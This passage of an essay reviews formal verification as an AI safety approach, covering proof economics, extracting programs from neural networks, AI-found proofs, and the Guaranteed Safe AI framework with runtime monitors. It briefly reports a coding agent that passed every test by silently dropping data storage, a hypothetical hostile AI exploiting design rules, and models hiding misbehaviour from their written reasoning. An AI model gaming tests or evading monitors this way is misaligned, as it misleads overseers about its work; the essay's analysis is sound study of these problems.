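The company is better off without the proof. A start-up that may not exist in a year has even less reason to buy one, and its customers will rarely pay extra to prevent a failure.

If 1,000 companies use the same library and face the same risk, the proof saves them $20 million together. But each company saves only $20,000, so none will pay $50,000 for the proof alone, and each waits for another to pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem. The companies could share the bill, but open-source projects often have nobody to organise this. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that nearly half of critical open-source software depends on one or two low-paid maintainers. Even if an AI company donates the proofs, these maintainers still have to review the corrections and keep the proofs up to date.

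Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* concludes that formal verification is uneconomical in most contexts. The exception is shared infrastructure, such as cryptography, where one error affects every system built on it. Nethermind sells verification, so its negative view of the wider market is more credible.

Developers may not use software even if it has been verified. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for encrypted connections, but most developers stayed with the unverified OpenSSL. Switching would have meant rewriting their applications, because miTLS offers a different set of functions. The verified compiler CompCert can produce slower programs than other compilers because nobody has verified some of the optimisations that the others use. AI could help by adapting verified code to existing applications and proving more optimisations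 correct.

### The rising cost of bugs

Bugs have become more dangerous because AI can find and exploit them. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6 percent were real, and 62.4 percent were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. If the 62.4 percent rate held for all 6,202, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities.

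Somebody has to confirm, report and fix each of these flaws. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, relays Anthropic's view that this work has become the bottleneck. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that developers should therefore prove vulnerabilities absent instead of racing to fix them one at a time. A proof that a program handles memory safely rules out a class of attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

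This is the best economic argument for verification, because it raises the value of a proof just as the price falls. If the risk to the company in the example rises from 2 to 10 percent, the expected saving rises from $20,000 to $100,000, and the proof becomes worth buying. But verification adds to the maintainers' work at first. Andrews and Zhang's project produced 418 bug reports about Python, and about 55 of them describe ways to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Developers can also prevent many memory errors by writing in a safer language such as Rust, which may cost less than proving theorems about C.

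### Proofs and faster programming

Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If agents write most code, human review may cost more than the proof. For example, ten hours of review at $100 an hour would cost $1,000, while a proof might cost $500. The reviewer would still have to read the specification, so the saving is largest where the specification is much shorter than the code.

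Proofs may also let agents make changes that engineers would consider too risky. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes how agents repeatedly changed lean-zip, a verified compression program, to make it faster. Lean checked the proof again after each change, and the agents could keep only versions that passed. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, while a program written in Rust took 5.77 seconds. Other libraries were faster than lean-zip, and lean-zip used more memory.

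The benchmark shows that verified code can be fast, but agents with good tests might have achieved the same speed without a proof. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business have said that verification gave them the confidence to try aggressive optimisations.

An agent can also make a program faster by dropping something nobody thought to specify. Lorica reports that a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test.

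## Turning what neural networks have learned into verified programs

To replace general-purpose AI with verified programs, people would have to turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code. They could reconstruct a network's algorithm from its weights, train a simpler, readable program to imitate the network, or have a language model write the program.

Suppose a network has learned to play the video game Pong. Researchers could work out from its weights how it predicts the ball's path. They could also record its moves in thousands of situations and fit rules to them, or ignore the network and ask a language model to write a program that plays Pong well.

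### Reading an algorithm out of the weights

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that reconstructs algorithms from very small networks without human help. Tegmark was one of the researchers. In one task, MIPS receives pairs of binary numbers with their sums and has to produce a program for addition. It works in four steps:

1. **Train a network.** MIPS uses a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one piece at a time and keeps a short list of numbers, called the hidden state, as its memory. MIPS looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
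2. **Simplify it.** Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and training arrives at one of them more or less at random. MIPS converts the weights into a tidier set that behaves the same way, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. **Turn it into a finite-state machine.** MIPS records the hidden states that occur and groups similar ones. For addition they form four tight clusters, so the network is in effect always in one of four states. MIPS labels each with two bits. A table of the next state for every state and input then describes the whole network.
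4. **Fit a formula.** MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table, and inserts them into a Python program.

For addition, the two bits turn out to be the latest digit of the sum and the carry. The formulas are:

> digit of the sum = 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the old carry are 1, otherwise 0
> new carry = 1 if at least two of them are 1, otherwise 0

This is the method children learn at school, though the network was trained only on examples. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, a step they did by hand.

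On other tasks, the hidden state stores whole numbers that have been scaled and shifted. If it takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, MIPS detects that all the gaps are multiples of 1.5 and can then rewrite the values as 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The simplification step can make the resulting program much easier to understand. Without it, the program MIPS produced for adding the last five numbers in a list was full of constants such as 198 and 483, which gave no hint of its purpose. With it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both versions were Python, so converting a network into code does not by itself make it understandable.

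MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples and three attempts at each task. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because language models have become far better at programming.

MIPS failed at some simple tasks, such as finding the largest number so far in a sequence. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no short formula fitted it. In others, the network stored information as a continuous quantity rather than in a fixed set of states. Michaud and colleagues had also left out any task that their networks could not learn perfectly. The score therefore shows how often MIPS could extract an algorithm from a tiny network that had learned a simple task perfectly, and is little evidence of how it would do on larger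 networks.

### Interpretability since MIPS

Language models can now do some of this analysis themselves. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and asked which game the network played. Astra had no tools and could not run the network. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) lists the result as four correct answers out of four.

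*LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that a good human researcher could do the same. The network's inputs corresponded to squares on the game's grid, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of code can map which squares affect the network most, and the map often reveals which game it is. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) adds that some of the experiments rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. Naming the game is also much easier than writing out the network's strategy, which a verified program would need.

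Astra also repaired a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by changing 0.016 percent of its weights, or about 128,000 numbers. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Honnibal points out that Astra wrote Python programs to make the repair rather than working from the raw weights alone. According to Goedecke, the model had one specific fault: it got stuck in loops during long answers. Astra could correct this without explaining how the model does mathematics.

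Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully explain its models by breaking them down into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One example is detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

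These decisions make it seem less likely that algorithms can be extracted from large networks. A monitor can be useful if it detects only one kind of misbehaviour, but an extracted program has to reproduce everything that makes the network useful. However, Lindsey attributes the change partly to the need for interpretability in present-day safety work, so the change does not show that full extraction is impossible.

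### Copying a network into a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm that copies what a neural network does without explaining its weights. The network has already learned a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. VIPER turns this policy into a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?" that ends in an action.

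VIPER first records the situations the network meets and the actions it chooses, and fits a tree to them. It then lets the tree play, and the tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network never reached. VIPER adds these situations to the data, along with the actions the network would have chosen in them, and fits a new tree. It repeats this process many times and keeps the best tree.

Some mistakes matter more than others. VIPER gives each situation a weight:

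> weight = expected score if the network keeps playing − expected score after the worst possible move

If the ball is far away, any move may still lead to a score of 20, so the weight is zero. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move would reduce the expected score from 20 to 12, the weight is 8. Training therefore gives priority to situations where the choice of move has a large effect on the score. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to get a perfect score on Atari Pong, while an older method that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

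Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a tree never loses at a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. But the SMT solver Z3 found a starting position from which the tree would lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

The researchers added a node that chose a safer move in this situation, and Z3 proved that no counterexample remained. The proof took less than five seconds and uses the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always comes back up within a fixed number of steps. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it had others.

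VIPER's results also support Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that neural networks are better than code at learning but not at running what they have learned. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. A method that trained a decision tree by trial and error scored 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER scored 200 with a tree that had a single test and two possible actions. A simple program was enough for the task, but it was much easier to find with a neural network.

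Harder tasks needed much larger trees. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4 percent less than the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues report no proof about this tree. Their proof that the pole stays up covers only ten time steps and a simplified model of the cart's motion. They could not prove that the tree for Atari's Pong never loses, because they had no exact description of how the game behaves.

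*MAVIPER* (2022) adapts VIPER to several agents acting at once, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot follow a deep tree's calculations, although a solver may still be able to check the tree.

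VIPER's Pong tree also received the position and speed of the ball and the paddle as numbers, rather than working from the screen image. According to the 2024 paper, recent systems of this kind assume that a neural network has already picked out the objects in the image. The readable program works from the network's output, so a proof about the program does not rule out errors such as the network mistaking a speck of dust for the ball.

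### Having a model write the program

Extraction and imitation both start from a particular network's behaviour, but a program written by a language model can use any method, including one unrelated to how the model's own weights work. The proof is about the program, so nobody has to understand the model.

The best example is the 3-SAT algorithm that AI discovered in October 2026. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula like this one true:

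> (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

Here, making a and c true and b and d false works. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible choices, which is about 10^30 for 100 variables. Better algorithms were known, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis said that the time always grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm:

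> 2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any c, the exponent therefore eventually falls below cn, which refutes the hypothesis.

Anthropic reports that a Claude model found the core of its own version with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost $350. Researchers then helped Claude present the result more clearly. Both companies supplied Lean proofs, and Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's Lean theorem states the intended result, though with a slightly weaker limit on the running time. Within days, other researchers published simpler versions of the argument.

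This is close to what Tegmark proposed, because a network made a discovery that people can now check, teach and improve without running the network. It also goes further than the Python interpreter and the verified compression program, which reproduced existing software.

But the algorithm has no practical use, because on any formula a computer could store, OpenAI's version amounts to trying every possibility. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the method that existing solvers use. The discovery is therefore evidence that AI can export new knowledge, but not that this knowledge makes a useful program.

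Mathematics and algorithms suit this approach unusually well. A formula either has a solution or not, so people agreed on the specification of 3-SAT decades before anyone found the algorithm. The model needs only the problem statement, not measurements from the outside world, and a proof checker can clearly accept or reject every attempt. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October collection solved 372 major open problems, including one about faster matrix multiplication, but that the AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given.

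Models can also write down some practical skills. Takehi and colleagues had Astra create small game-playing networks without letting it practise the games, and these outplayed networks that had trained for 100 million steps. According to Honnibal, Astra wrote Python programs to produce its networks. Astra had evidently worked out good strategies from its general knowledge, and could perhaps have written them as ordinary code instead. But the games were simple, and playing well doesn't prove that a program will never lose.

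### Perception, translation and conversation

A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, three for each pixel, which give its levels of red, green and blue. To specify a program that recognises cats, someone would have to define which combinations of these numbers show a cat. People can easily label photographs but cannot state the rule they use. Programmers spent decades writing rules about edges, shapes and textures before trained neural networks outperformed those rules.

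Translation has the same problem. A program translating "you" into French has to choose between "tu" and "vous", and the right choice depends on how well the speakers know each other and sometimes on what they want to imply. Learned systems outperformed hand-written grammars and dictionaries here too. In conversation, even the goal is unclear, since a reply that comforts one person may annoy another. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learned algorithms outperform traditional ones on many tasks, "from translation to general-purpose reasoning".

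People can still prove partial properties. One is robustness, which means that small changes to an input never change the answer:

> for every input s within distance ε of s₀, answer(s) = answer(s₀)

For a cat recogniser, a proof of robustness could show that no slight change in brightness switches the label on a particular photograph from "cat" to "dog". But the original label could still be wrong, since a program that labels every photograph "cat" is also perfectly robust.

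Such proofs are also harder for networks than for simple programs. Bastani and colleagues measured the robustness of a decision tree for Pong at five points, taking just under three seconds for each. On a small neural network, a leading tool of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the points and had not finished the fifth after an hour. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that a model with even a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. It also warns that conclusions reached by treating a network's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real network.

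A neural network is already a program, but copying its weights into a Python file as a long list of constants would not make it any easier to verify. For perception and translation, the bigger obstacle is that nobody can write the formal specification that a better program would have to satisfy.

### Whether verified programs can compete

*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. The speaker doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning "at the things machine learning is best at". The speaker argues that people should use verified software wherever it is better, but that they will still want learned models for a "residual" of tasks, and the risks from those models will remain.

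Suppose a hospital can choose between a verified program that finds 80 percent of tumours in X-ray images and a neural network that finds 95 percent. The proof might guarantee that the program never crashes or mixes up two patients' files, but most doctors and patients would still prefer the network. A company that insisted on verified programs for such tasks would lose customers to a competitor that offered neural networks.

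One reply, drawn from Tegmark's case for tool AI, is that much valuable work has clear rules. Banks have to transfer money without losing any, airlines have to assign crews within limits on working hours, and engineers have to calculate whether a beam will hold. A better algorithm for any of these tasks could be worth a great deal, and customers would not need the neural network that discovered it.

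Research can also produce useful results that aren't programs. If an AI designs a new cancer drug, the chemical formula is already usable without the AI. Doctors would test the drug in patients, as they do now, because no proof about software could show that it works.

The reply is weaker for the tasks that people now bring to language models. Ordinary software already handles much of the work that has clear rules. People turned to AI largely for work that software could not do, such as drafting a letter or answering a vaguely worded question. Verified programs could improve the systems that do this work but would not replace them.

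An unverified system can do some of these tasks without being a general agent. A network can read X-rays better than any hand-written program and be unable to do anything else. People could therefore combine verified programs with narrow learned models for perception. Conversation is harder to separate from general ability, because a system that can discuss anything needs to know something about every subject.

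### Testing Tegmark's conjecture

To test whether the exportable fraction of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence, researchers could choose a wide range of tasks and give them to a series of increasingly capable models. For each task, they would measure how well the model does directly, and how well the best program it can write does without any help from a network:

> exported fraction = score of the program / score of the model

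The programs would need a size limit, or a model could pass the test by copying a network's weights into the code. Researchers would also have to record what anyone had proved about each program, because a good image recogniser in Python would be evidence that knowledge can be exported, but not that it can be verified.

The result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Suppose an older model can do 100 tasks and write good programs for 30 of them, while a newer one can do 300 and write good programs for 60. The number of exported abilities has doubled, but the fraction has fallen from 30 to 20 percent. The conjecture would be false for these models, even though export had become much more useful. Yet a test of the same two models on only mathematics and programming tasks might seem to confirm it.

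The rising scores on verified-programming benchmarks are therefore weak evidence for the conjecture, since every task already has a specification or a precise description. Better evidence would come from tasks where learned systems have always outperformed hand-written programs. If each new generation of models wrote image-recognition programs that came closer to the accuracy of the best networks, the conjecture would look much more plausible. If the accuracy gap stayed the same while the models became far better at other programming, that would count against it.

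Past predictions about the limits of AI are a reason for caution. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of a research paper's informal proofs and checking them. By November 2026, Fortnow had acknowledged failing to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. More of the work therefore happens where people cannot read it, which could make the model's methods harder to turn into programs. But a person who multiplies two numbers in their head can usually explain the method. Researchers could check whether Mythos can too by asking it to write a program for each kind of problem it solves without written reasoning, and then testing the programs on new examples.

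## Proofs about effects in the physical world

A proof about a car's braking software can show that the software sends the right signal to the brakes. Proving that the car will stop before it hits something is harder, because stopping also depends on the road, the tyres and the brakes. This second proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The weather and other drivers, unlike processors, were not built to match a model.

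### A braking controller

Suppose a car's brakes can reduce its speed by at least 6 metres per second every second on a flat road. On a downhill slope of 10 percent, which drops one metre for every ten metres forward, gravity takes away about 1 of those 6. If the car never drives on steeper roads, its stopping distance from speed v is at most:

> v² / (2 × 5) = v² / 10

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), this is 40 metres. The controller brakes fully as soon as the distance d to an obstacle shrinks to v²/10. To prove that the car stops in time, ignoring any delay in the brakes, an engineer can use the invariant:

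> v² ≤ 10d

The invariant v² ≤ 10d holds when braking begins. For each metre the car then travels, 10d falls by 10 and v² falls by at least 10, so the invariant stays true. When d reaches zero, v² must also be zero, so the car has stopped.

Suppose the car is going down a slope of 20 percent. Gravity reduces its deceleration by about 2 m/s², so v² falls by only 8 per metre. After 40 metres v² has fallen from 400 to 80, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, or 32 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it covers only slopes of up to 10 percent. A proof checker could not have warned of this, because the proof contains no mistake. Ice on a flat road would have a similar effect.

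### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI should have to provide guarantees about its effects on the world. Its framework has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how reliably the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right.

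The result can be a proof that harm never happens in the model, or an upper limit on its probability. Suppose measurements show that at most 1 in 10,000 emergency stops happens on a road that is too steep or slippery, and that the brakes fail in at most 1 in 100,000. The proof covers all other stops, so:

> probability of a collision ≤ 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011

This is about one collision in 9,000 stops. The two failure rates come from measurements, and a proof checker cannot verify them.

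Under the framework, a neural network can control the car without being turned into ordinary code, as long as the verifier can show that the whole system is safe. Engineers also don't have to define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, because they can specify that the car must not hit anything. The proof still has to assume a limit on how often the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options:

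| Component | In the braking example | A weak version | A very strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations for the car, with a maximum slope | A neural network that simulates the world and that nobody can interpret | A model with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The car stops before the obstacle | People judge whether the system seems safe | A formal statement of everything people might want |
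| Verifier | A proof that uses the invariant | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

### Errors in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of an unreliable world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

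If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. A controller that acts ten times a second reaches 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. To guarantee 99.9 percent safety over that time, ε would have to be about one in a million. The formula underestimates safety because it treats every error in the model as an accident, and most errors are harmless.

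However, somebody has to estimate ε. An estimate from ordinary driving would not apply if an attacker looked for conditions in which the model was wrong. A model that is accurate on average may also fail in the situations that matter. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

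Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence for the value of models, but engineers achieved the improvement without machine-checked proofs.

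### Whether proofs can apply to the world

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published one of the most detailed critiques of this approach. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about systems of symbols, and the physical world is not one.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even whether a faulty transistor might stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. Eliminating the software risk entirely would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

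Omohundro replied that people cross millions of bridges safely because engineers have good models and design rules. An AI could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof. A critic objected that these rules work because the engineers who use them want the bridge to stand. A hostile AI could follow every rule and still design a bridge that collapses, by exploiting a case the rules do not cover. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would probably not withstand a powerful adversary and wants engineers to develop stricter ones. Nobody has yet written those rules, and writing them would be harder than proving that a design follows them.

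Omohundro also argues that the known laws of physics predict everything in ordinary human experience, but knowing the laws does not make the calculations possible. Engineers cannot work out from particle physics how a particular tyre will grip a wet road, so they measure it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models derived from basic physics would take an immense amount of computation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a research aim and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

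Omohundro's more practical reply is that people can design systems to be easy to verify, so they do not need a method that works for every existing machine. For example, proving that a driverless train will stop in time is much easier than proving it for a car, because the railway company knows every slope on the line and can fence the track.

### Complexity and missing data

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model, because they involve human bodies and minds. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, for instance, someone would have to predict who will repeat it, to whom, and in what context.

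Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied in general terms to this kind of objection. They reason that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan the system might carry out, while an attacker's model only has to be good enough for one plan to work and could be a neural network that nobody understands.

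A stronger reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends models that include everything that could happen, and perhaps some things that could not. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. The braking proof uses one, since it assumes only that the slope is at most 10 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people similarly, with a set of things a person might do, all of which the proof has to cover.

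Choosing the set is difficult. If the model includes pedestrians who step into the road at any moment, engineers cannot prove that a car is safe at 72 km/h near a pavement, because it needs 40 metres to stop. If the model includes only pedestrians who look first, the proof will not cover a child who runs after a ball. Engineers can use probabilities for behaviour they have measured and cautious limits for the rest, but they cannot avoid this trade-off.

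Dickson's third objection concerns data about the starting conditions. In 2024 researchers published a 1.4-petabyte map of about a millionth of a human brain. At that level of detail, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and it would still not be enough to predict what the brain will do.

Omohundro's answer is that some properties can be proved without simulating a system from its exact starting state. Consider a weight of mass m that moves back and forth on a spring of stiffness k, without friction. If x is its distance from the centre and v its speed, its energy E stays constant:

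> E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The first term is never negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). An engineer who knows only the maximum energy can therefore calculate a limit on how far the weight will ever move. Ammann makes the same point about temperature, noting that a safety proof may need to show only that it stays below 50 degrees, not its exact value. This method works for many machines, but nobody has found a comparable quantity that limits what a human brain will do.

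Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems but doubted that it would help much with models and data before it became superintelligent. For example, a better theorem prover cannot determine how slippery a road is.

### The dispute over DNA synthesizers

The two sides disagree most sharply about machines that make DNA, partly because they have different theorems in mind. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted these machines to operate only with a proof of safety. Dickson took this to mean that a computer would have to predict whether any given sequence could harm people. That might require simulating a virus over years in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

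Omohundro replied that the proposal was much narrower. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine keeps to it:

> for every sequence s, the machine makes s only if s is on the approved list

This requires no biology, because people decide what goes on the list. But Dickson's reading had some basis. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but they also give the example of an AI that verifies whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set limit. Their world model for this example is the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

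Ammann proposes a way to do part of the harder task. To infect a person, a virus has to enter human cells. A computer could compare every protein that a sequence codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let a virus in. The computer would need to model only a tiny patch of the cell's surface, not the whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not detect other kinds of harm, such as a virus that destroys crops. Ammann accepts that the test is too hard for current technology.

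The approved list has weaknesses too. Someone could make several permitted fragments and join them into a forbidden sequence, unless the board considered such combinations. Researchers also could not make a new sequence until the board approved it.

Dickson also points out that, even with the narrow theorem, the buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden switch. Omohundro wants the hardware to detect tampering and erase the secret keys it needs to operate. That would protect against later changes, but people would still have to inspect the factory or trust the manufacturer.

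### ARIA's programme

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the revised plan, dated May 2026, for the formal verification programme of the British research agency ARIA. The programme includes physical systems and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools because AI had improved faster than expected. The agency also no longer counts on early international agreement to require such safeguards.

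The first task is to develop better modelling languages. A model of a power grid has to describe switches that are either on or off, currents that vary continuously, weather that can be forecast only roughly, and perhaps a neural network that controls part of the system. Engineers usually describe these in separate mathematical languages. ARIA wants a common foundation for combining those languages, which can also represent uncertainty that can't be expressed as a probability.

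The second is to make use of neural certificates. A certificate is a function that proves a system safe if it meets certain conditions. In the braking example, the function is:

> B = v² − 10d

It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is at most zero whenever braking begins.
2. B is greater than zero in every collision.
3. While the car brakes, B never rises from zero or below to above zero.

Together, these conditions rule out a collision. An engineer can find this formula by hand, but a system with dozens of variables and a neural network controller may need a function that nobody could guess. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the method. Software trains the network on samples of the model's behaviour, and then an SMT solver uses the full model to check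 the conditions everywhere. As in counterexample-guided synthesis, any state that breaks a condition can be added to the training samples for the next round.

A certificate is usually much easier to check than to find, but like any other proof, it depends on the world model. On a 20 percent slope, the braking certificate does not satisfy the third condition.

The programme's third tool, runtime monitoring, is meant to catch such cases. It compares sensor readings with the model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the two disagree. The backup must take over early enough to prevent harm. If a tilt sensor detects the 20 percent slope when the car is 40 metres from the obstacle, it is too late to prevent the crash, whereas a map showing the slope could have allowed the car to slow down before it reached the hill.

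Ammann's earlier reply to critics describes a way to deal with this. An advanced AI drives the car, but the system repeatedly checks that a backup controller could still bring the car to a safe stop after the next two steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. Engineers then only have to verify the AI's actions a moment ahead, and don't have to prove anything about how it chooses them. The backup controller and the check still rely on a model of the road.

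Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports runtime monitoring but argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless. This is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but a monitor is still useful alongside a theorem because it checks whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

### Results so far

The clearest success is in aviation and predates the framework. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of part of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions and that American aviation authorities have since adopted. The proof assumes that the aircraft follow the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults. The researchers used simulations to study many of the problems the verification uncovered.

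Neural certificates have worked on small systems. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained controllers and certificates together for four simulated systems, including a pendulum that has to swing up and balance without spinning too fast. Each certificate established at least a 95 percent probability that the system would reach its goal without entering a forbidden state. That is impressive for a neural controller but far too low for a car, because it guarantees only a 36 percent chance that 20 independent runs will all succeed. A weaker method based on samples worked with ten variables, but its conditions may fail for a small fraction of possible states.

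For energy, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) combines a learned controller with a layer that enforces hard limits on its actions. The study measures safety by the most heavily loaded power line:

> margin = 1 − highest load as a share of a line's limit

If three power lines carry 60, 75 and 92 percent of their limits, the margin is 0.08, the unused fraction of the most heavily loaded line's limit. The researchers trained controllers on a small benchmark grid and then tested them, without further training, on one with 118 connection points. A layer that checks the controller's proposed actions can stop a bad one, but tests on benchmark grids do not prove that a real grid will respond as the model predicts.

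ARIA also funds a project at Oxford to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that grid operators have not adopted learned methods for this because the methods lack safety guarantees. The project's main results by 2026 were a method for coordinating many devices within the network's limits and a demonstration that data centres could help stabilise the grid. Both are useful, but neither is a formal guarantee for a working grid.

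Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for play. Nobody has proved a limit on how far this approximation can differ from a real bat.

Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. A defender replied that the framework was less than a year old. AI has since produced impressive proofs about software, but the results for physical systems still come mostly from simulations and small test systems.

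### Where the models are good enough

Ammann considers the approach best suited to areas that scientists understand well and where small differences do not quickly grow into large ones. It suits tasks that depend on the average behaviour of many people better than tasks that depend on one person's choices. For example, a grid operator can forecast a city's electricity demand without knowing when each resident will boil a kettle.

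| Task | What the model has to cover | Quality of current models |
|---|---|---|
| Make only approved DNA sequences | The machine and its list | Good, if the hardware resists tampering |
| Keep power lines within their limits | The grid, and the range of supply and demand | Good under conditions that engineers have measured |
| Warn aircraft of collisions | Flight paths and pilots' responses | Good, if pilots follow the warnings |
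| Drive through a city | Roads, weather and other people | Partial |
| Decide whether a new DNA sequence is harmful | Much of human biology | Poor |
| Give harmless advice | The user's mind and circumstances | Poor |

Dalrymple and colleagues were more ambitious in 2024, with examples that included household robots, medical diagnosis and an AI that would stabilise the climate. In its 2026 plan, ARIA starts with cybersecurity and intends to move on to areas such as energy and transport as the tools improve. For climate science and the spread of disease, ARIA aims to make models easier to inspect and combine, not to certify an AI that acts on them.

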